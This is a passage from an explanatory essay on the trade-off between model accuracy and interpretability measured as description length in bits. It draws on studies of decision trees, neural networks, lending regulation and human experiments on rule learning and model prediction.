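| 2 | Change subsidized lunches to −0.59 | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add share of English learners, −0.18 | 0.099 |
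| 4 | Add spending per student, 0.07 | 0.097 |

The first step doesn't reduce the error, but it prepares for later steps that do. Choosing the largest possible improvement at every step would reduce the error faster at first but leave a larger error at the end.

We can estimate the value of these steps in bits by assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Reducing the squared error from 0.122 to 0.097 then saves ½ log₂(0.122/0.097), or 0.165 bits per school. The longer model has three more coefficients, each of which takes ½ log₂ n bits for n schools, and it needs another 6.4 bits to specify which three of the nine other features it uses. The savings equal these extra bits at about 100 schools. The lowest error that any linear model of the ten features can reach is 0.095. Reaching it would save only another 0.015 bits per school and could take six more coefficients, in which case the savings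 would equal the extra bits at roughly 2,200 schools.

### One comparison converted into bits

A comparison from a semiconductor factory shows a much larger gap in accuracy. In *TIP* (2018), Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues predicted whether a machine would etch too much metal, too little or the right amount from each wafer, a disc that holds many chips, using 5,104 measurements for each of 100,023 wafers. A neural network was right 91.2% of the time and a decision tree 74.3%. The engineer preferred the tree because trees were familiar.

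They then trained a second tree, weighting each training wafer by the network's confidence in the correct answer, so wafers that were easy for the network to classify counted more. This tree's accuracy was 77.1%.

Converting these results into bits takes several assumptions:

- The receiver already has the measurements and needs only the three-way outcomes.
- The accuracies come from the most recent 30% of the wafers, and we assume that they hold for all 100,023.
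- The code lists which predictions are wrong and uses one more bit per error to say which of the other two outcomes occurred.
- The network has five layers of 1,024 units and so about 9.43 million weights. We assume that 8 bits per weight are enough to keep its accuracy.
- Each tree has 100 leaves. A question takes 12.3 bits to name a measurement and 8 bits for a threshold. Each leaf takes 1.6 bits to name an outcome, and the tree's shape takes 199 bits.

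| Model | Accuracy | Model bits | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 74.3% | 2,400 | 107,900 | 110,300 |
| Second tree | 77.1% | 2,400 | 100,500 | 102,900 |
| Network, stored weights | 91.2% | 75.4 million | 51,800 | 75.5 million |

Compared with the first tree, the network adds about 4.5 million model bits per percentage point of accuracy and saves about 3,300 bits per point on the errors. These figures are averages, not marginal rates. The two total lengths would be equal at about 134 million wafers. To beat the second tree on total length, the network would have to take less than about 51,000 bits, or 0.005 bits per weight, and no code that stores every weight separately could come close to that. A prequential code could beat the second tree if the network's loss averaged less than about 1.03 bits per wafer while it was learning.

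The second tree is 2.8 points more accurate than the first and, if the two are the same size, needs no extra model bits. The first tree was therefore not the best available at its length, and some of its gap to the network was not due to readability. Even if the second tree had 300 more leaves than the first, its total description length would still be shorter.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose a quantity that resembles a price of accuracy in bits. It measures how much a more complex model can help a simple target model. A method of passing information from the complex model to the target is "δ-interpretable" if it reduces the target's error to at most δ times its original value without changing the kind of model the target is. For the two trees, the error falls from 25.7% to 22.9%, so δ is 0.89.

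They then ask for the minimum number of additional bits per training sample that the target model needs for a given improvement, and the maximum number that the complex model can supply. If the complex model can supply more than the target model needs, the improvement may be possible. They leave calculating both quantities to future work.

These bits would measure the help a model receives in training, whereas the shadow price measures the length of the finished model. If the network's confidence is rounded to one of four levels, it takes 2 bits per wafer, or 140,000 bits for the 70,000 wafers in the training data, but the resulting tree may still take only 2,400 bits.

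A more accurate complex model also doesn't necessarily help a simple one more. In a test on handwritten digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues used five networks to train the same small one. The most accurate, with 1.2 million parameters, reduced the small network's error by about 2%, while one with only 50,000 parameters reduced it by about 5%. The largest network was almost completely confident on nearly 98% of the images, so its confidence scores gave little information about which images were easier.

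### When only the input is readable

Short rule lists are rarely an option for language tasks, so some researchers make only part of the system readable. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They break each text into simple statements and turn those into triples such as "girl, CapableOf, play", using 28 fixed relations. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters then receives only these triples and some general knowledge in the same form.

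They define the price of interpretability as the accuracy this model loses compared with an identical model trained on the original text:

| Test | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from triples | Price in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, based on image captions | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| ANLI round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

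ANLI's questions, which people wrote to fool language models, often depend on details that the triples lose. For example, "since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple. Adding about 600,000 training examples raised accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points on average, so more data alone seems unlikely to close the gap. The gap on SNLI is less certain, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

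With the code used for the wafers, the loss is 0.08 bits per question on SNLI and 0.25 on the first round of ANLI. The ANLI loss is about seven times as large in percentage points but only three times as large in bits, because errors are rarer on SNLI.

The less accurate version gives an auditor a complete list of the information the classifier used. The auditor can check the list, correct any line that is wrong, and run the classifier again. The model is no shorter, since the classifier has 0.8 billion parameters in both versions, and nobody can follow how it gets from the triples to an answer.

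### When requiring transparency is inefficient

A regulator could require lenders to use only models that it can read in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses an economic model to study when this is worth the lost accuracy. In the economic model, a lender chooses a predictive model of whether applicants will repay. The regulator's goals differ slightly from the lender's. For example, it may want smaller gaps between groups or more caution about recessions. It can understand only a linear summary of the predictions using a few features.

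The regulator can allow only linear models of those few features, which gives it complete control, or it can allow any model whose linear summary matches the one it wants. In the second case, the lender follows the regulator's instructions for the part the summary covers and does as it likes with the rest.

Suppose the summary covers past defaults but not whether an applicant has a home-equity credit line, which half of all applicants have, independently of past defaults. The lender would raise the predicted chance of repayment by 4 percentage points for people with a credit line and lower it by 4 for everyone else. A simple model ignores credit lines. The regulator's loss is the average squared difference from the predictions it would prefer:

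| Adjustment the regulator wants for a credit line | Loss with the simple model | Loss with the complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Up 3 points with one, down 3 without | 9 | 1 |
| Down 1 point with one, up 1 without | 1 | 25 |

In the first row, the regulator and the lender nearly agree, and banning the complex model loses useful information. In the second row, the regulator worries that people with credit lines will be riskier in a recession, and the ban is better. In general, full transparency is best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the regulator's disagreement with the lender. So a regulator has to consider both the accuracy gap and how much of the disagreement its summary would miss.

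Blattner and colleagues used credit records to compare ways of regulating a lender's model. Their complex model used more than 500 features and was trained on over 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a very simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Allowing the complex model but regulating a general-purpose summary of it reduced the gap to 0.9 points. When the summary instead used the features most closely related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good.

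The first policy limits the length of the whole model, while the second limits only the length of what the regulator reads. A short summary can work well under the second policy because it needs to cover only the disagreement. But the regulator has to know in advance what the disagreement is about. A summary designed to reveal group differences could miss a data error that affects every group equally, whereas someone reading a fully transparent model might notice it.

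## Whether a shorter description is easier to understand

A regulator that limits lenders to short models assumes, as many researchers do, that people understand short descriptions better than long ones. For example, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares programs that play the video game Seaquest and measures their interpretability "without human studies", by counting rules and the conditions a reader has to check. One program has 16 rules and needs about 24 checks per decision, while another has four rules and needs three. But the four rules only choose among skills that neural networks carry out, and the count leaves out those networks, just as the bank's code left out the definition of its composite flag.

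### Limited memory and limited time

The case for counting bits starts from human limits. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that an explanation can hold only so much information before it overwhelms readers. As models grow, explanations of them therefore have to leave out more.

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can contain a lot of information if the reader already knows it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Nine arbitrary letters take about 42 bits. For a reader who knows 100 common abbreviations, the three abbreviations take about 20 bits.

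A decision tree with five questions is clearly easier to follow than one with 5,000. It is less clear whether the shorter of two models is easier to understand when both are short enough to read.

### Feldman's amoebas

The best evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to understand comes from an experiment in Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Participants saw drawings of amoebas with three or four yes/no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Each species had its own membership rule. Participants studied every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which were members.

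Feldman measured each rule by its Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not". The experiment covered 41 types of rule and 215 people. People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled as members. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

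Six of the 41 types divide eight amoebas into two groups of four. Psychologists had already ranked these by difficulty in 1961, and Feldman's lengths match that ranking exactly. However, Feldman found the formulas with approximate methods, and two of them can be shortened:

| Members of the species | Feldman's length | Shortest length found | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is absent | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
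| *a* and *b* are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | Second |
| *c* is present and *b* absent, or *c* and *a* are both absent | 6 | 4 | Tied for third |
| At most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | Tied for third |
| All three are present, or *a* is absent and *b* and *c* are not both present | 6 | 6 | Tied for third |
| An even number of features is present | 10 | 10 | Hardest |

With the shorter formulas, length still identifies the easiest and hardest types, but it no longer separates the second type from the third or explains why three types are equally hard. Other types in the experiment may also have shorter formulas, so the true relationship between length and difficulty could be weaker or stronger than Feldman reported.

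The result also depends on the language used to describe the rules. People found "an even number of features is present" the hardest rule, but it is short in English, and a language with a symbol for "exactly one of these two" can express it with only three feature mentions. In a code that lists a yes or no for each of the eight amoebas, each of the six rules takes eight bits. Length predicts difficulty here because Feldman chose a language that seems to suit human learners.

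In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) asked how far the result extends beyond such logical rules. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it to categories defined on two dimensions, some of them highly irregular, and found that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned. In Feldman's original experiment, though, people never saw a formula, so it shows only that short rules are easier to learn from examples, not that they are easier to read.

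### Short programs that are hard to predict

Finzi and colleagues describe pseudorandom generators as short programs that stretch a random seed into a much longer sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it.

Suppose a lender approves loans by feeding a secret 128-bit seed and each application's number into a pseudorandom generator. The program and seed might take 10,000 bits, fewer than many neural networks. Someone who sees only the decisions will never find a pattern in them. Someone who also has the program and seed can compute any decision and see from the code that the decisions are arbitrary. In one sense, that person understands the lender very well, but they still can't predict a decision by looking at the application, because no rule simpler than the program predicts the results.

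A short program may also take a very long time to run. The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as, roughly, the time that its shortest or nearly shortest programs take to produce it. A repeated pattern is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, since its shortest program contains the record and prints it. AlphaZero's weights seem to be deep, because the only short program known to produce them repeats all the training.

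Deep objects often have descriptions that are longer than the shortest one but more useful. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid follow two rules: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Finzi and colleagues point out that these rules produce patterns that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer who can't simulate every step can learn the kinds of pattern instead. A catalogue of them adds nothing that the rules don't already imply, so the shortest description leaves it out. But a person trying to predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead would get more help from the catalogue than from the rules.

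### What compression removes

A good code removes everything that the receiver could work out without it. Here is the bank's first rule in its own code, rounded up to whole bits, and in English at eight bits a character:

| Form | Rule | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 010011110110000101101 | 21 |
| Spelled out | If the borrower has missed payments before and has no savings, the chance is 45%. | 648 |

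In the compressed version, 01 means there are two conditions, 00111 1 means feature 7 must be "yes", 01100 0 means feature 12 must be "no", and 0101101 means the probability is 45%. If one digit of a feature number is wrong, the code describes a different rule, with no sign of the error. A reader of the English version would notice most misprints and could usually correct them.

Software can turn the 21 bits back into English, so the bank can measure length with the short code and show people the long version. This doesn't help when compression changes the ideas in the description as well as the notation. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Such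 directions may be shorter than a list of turns, but they are much harder to follow.

Lage and colleagues tested a milder form of compression. Their participants used sets of rules to choose foods or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some rules contained the same group of conditions more than once. In one version, each group was written out wherever it occurred. In the other, it had a name and a separate definition, and the rules used the name. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

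| Change | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more repeated group of conditions | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming the groups instead of writing them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

Naming a group of conditions can shorten a description. In the bank's code, a group of three conditions that appears twice takes about 32 bits written out both times and about 29 bits defined once. But the named version slowed readers more than several extra lines would have. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of this study, found a similar delay of 12 to 15 seconds.

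The delay may disappear for people who use the same terms every day, as a loan officer might. Participants had no chance to get used to a name because each question was about a new alien. Lage and colleagues also suspect that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. They analyzed only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed practice questions, so the times describe readers who were already fairly good at the task. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed.

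### When people prefer longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe two ways to identify an elephant. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell elephants from other animals. "It is large, heavy and gray, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" adds five conditions and doesn't identify elephants any better, but it gives a much clearer idea of what an elephant is.

Rules learned from data show the same contrast. In a collection of 8,124 mushroom records, the rule "a mushroom with a foul odor is poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms without error. Another rule covers 2,192 without error but uses five conditions, including veil color and gill spacing. Fürnkranz and colleagues think longer rules like this one look more convincing.

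To test this, they showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases, and asked which was more plausible. Across all their experiments, they collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about mushrooms, movies, traffic accidents and quality of life in cities. People did not generally prefer the short rules, and in two of the four topics they preferred the longer ones.

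These judgments are about persuasion rather than understanding. The participants did not have to apply the rules, and irrelevant detail can make a rule seem more plausible. Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review mostly found that people used smaller models faster or more accurately. People may therefore find a model easy to use but unconvincing.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduces equations for financial decisions to progressively simpler rules. Its 36 respondents found the simpler versions easier, but the version they would use in practice varied with their profession. Some simplified rules still classified cases well but were no longer faithful to the original equation.

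### Using a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a shorter, visible model helps people make decisions. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for all the ordinary apartments in the test. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

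In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, as the case for short descriptions implies. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, worse even than people who saw no formula, although its nine numbers describe the model completely and take only about 60 bits at the bank's precision.

Seeing the formula didn't help people use the model well. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, but participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box. The formula also made it harder to spot a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people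 who did not.

A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the formula became better at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably distracted people from the apartment.

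A later study, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), compared readable models with real black boxes. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted which students would fail or which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black box and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. They had to predict each model's output for a new case and name the feature that had the most influence on its predictions overall.

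The difference between black boxes and readable models was not statistically significant on either task. Participants also found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a tree did worst at naming the most important feature, often choosing the one at the top even when another mattered more.

This is weak evidence that black boxes are as understandable as readable models. Every participant saw a ranking of the features by importance, which may have been enough to answer many of the questions. Each person also made only one prediction per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the finding fits the apartment results. People who used the black box without extra explanations had less to read, even though the model was longer, so a short explanation of a long model may suit readers better than the full text of a shorter model.

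### Predictable models with billions of weights

A model's length can also be a poor guide to how well people learn to predict it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants saw the ranking but not the rule behind it. After practicing with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

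Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. Its concept must come readily to mind and form a single idea, and the algorithm must apply that concept as the person would. Five of the algorithms met all three. Two of these were very simple, ranking posts by number of likes or by date. Another two used ratings of writing quality or factual tone from GPT-4o, a large language model. People predicted the five correctly 85% of the time on average, and each one at least about 80% of the time. They predicted the other 20 correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

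Some of those 20 were extremely short. One ranked posts by how many first-person pronouns they contained, and another by the share of commas in their punctuation. A program for either would take a tiny fraction of the bits in GPT-4o. People failed because they didn't think to look for pronouns or commas.

Feldman's participants didn't have this problem, because the amoebas had only a few features, all easy to see. Length predicted difficulty when the learner already had the right vocabulary, but Popowski and colleagues' participants had to find the vocabulary themselves. Their study shows that people can anticipate a huge model if its behavior matches a concept they already have. It doesn't show that short written rules are hard to follow, because anyone told "it counts commas" could probably have predicted that algorithm easily.

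### Counting bits for a particular reader

One way to fix the measure is to count only the bits a particular reader still needs. In theory, this count is the length of the shortest program that produces the model from everything the reader already knows.

Nobody can write down everything a person knows, but experiments could provide a rough code. If researchers asked a group of people how posts might be ranked, an idea that half of them suggested, such as likes, would take one bit, and an idea that one in 1,000 suggested, such as commas, would take about ten. Researchers would have to collect these guesses for each group of readers and each subject. The code would also need extra bits wherever the reader's concept differs from the model's, for example if the reader and the model classify different posts as well written.

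The price of accuracy would then depend on the reader, and a single figure could apply only to people who share a vocabulary. Suppose a condition that uses the bank's composite flag lowers the error rate by one percentage point. The condition takes about 5 bits for a loan officer who knows the flag, but about 18 for a customer, who also needs the flag's definition.

### Charging for computing time

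A second repair also counts the work of using a description. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This suits computers that search for programs, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. But it greatly understates the work for a person. A running time of 10²⁰ steps adds only about 66 bits, yet a person working through the program at one step a second would need about three trillion years.

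A strict time limit, like the one in the definition of epiplexity, avoids this problem. For rules, we could instead count the conditions a reader checks per decision, as the Seaquest comparison does. This count measures something different from length. The bank's rule list takes 67.5 bits, while the equivalent tree takes 189 and is harder to read in full. But the tree is no slower to use, because a reader checks the same conditions in the same order with either one, between two and six per borrower.

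This method can give everyone the same total in bits, provided they agree on a computer, a time limit and a rate for converting steps into bits. But the agreed computer would differ from any actual reader. A check that takes a loan officer one second might take a new customer a minute, and Lage and colleagues' experiment suggests that some kinds of step take people much longer than others.

### Testing readers directly

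The third repair is to let people study a model for a fixed time and then measure how well they predict its answers. Feldman's experiment already has this form. The result can be expressed in bits. In Popowski and colleagues' study, recording which of two posts the algorithm ranked higher takes one bit if the receiver can only guess. If the receiver already has predictions, correcting them takes 0.61 bits per pair when they are right 85% of the time and 0.995 bits when they are right 54% of the time. The participants had therefore learned about 0.39 bits per pair about the predictable algorithms and almost nothing about the others.

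This measure requires a sample of readers, a reading time and a set of test cases, and the choice of cases affects the result. On ordinary apartments, the people with the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best, but they had difficulty correcting its worst mistake, which a test limited to ordinary apartments would not have shown.

People can predict a model's decisions accurately without understanding how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of varying correctness for a simulated AI that classified graphs by their peaks and troughs. Some predicted its decisions accurately but described its rule incorrectly, and even fully correct explanations did not guarantee accurate predictions. In Popowski and colleagues' study, 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time using a theory that had little or nothing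 to do with the real algorithm. Posts with many likes tend to have many retweets, so a person who thinks a feed ranks posts by retweets will often predict correctly even if it ranks them by likes.

Testing people is also too slow for finding the best available model. CORELS can compare huge numbers of rule lists, but testing each list on people would require new participants who hadn't seen the earlier versions. A researcher could test a few models and fit a formula that predicts the results for others, as Feldman did with Boolean complexity. That formula would hold only for models and readers similar to those tested.

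The trade-off would then be measured as the extra reading time, or the loss in people's ability to predict the model's output, for one more point of accuracy. It would differ between groups, and no fixed conversion factor could always turn one group's figure into another's. For example, if teachers predict a tree better than a linear formula and accountants do the opposite, the two groups disagree about which model is simpler.
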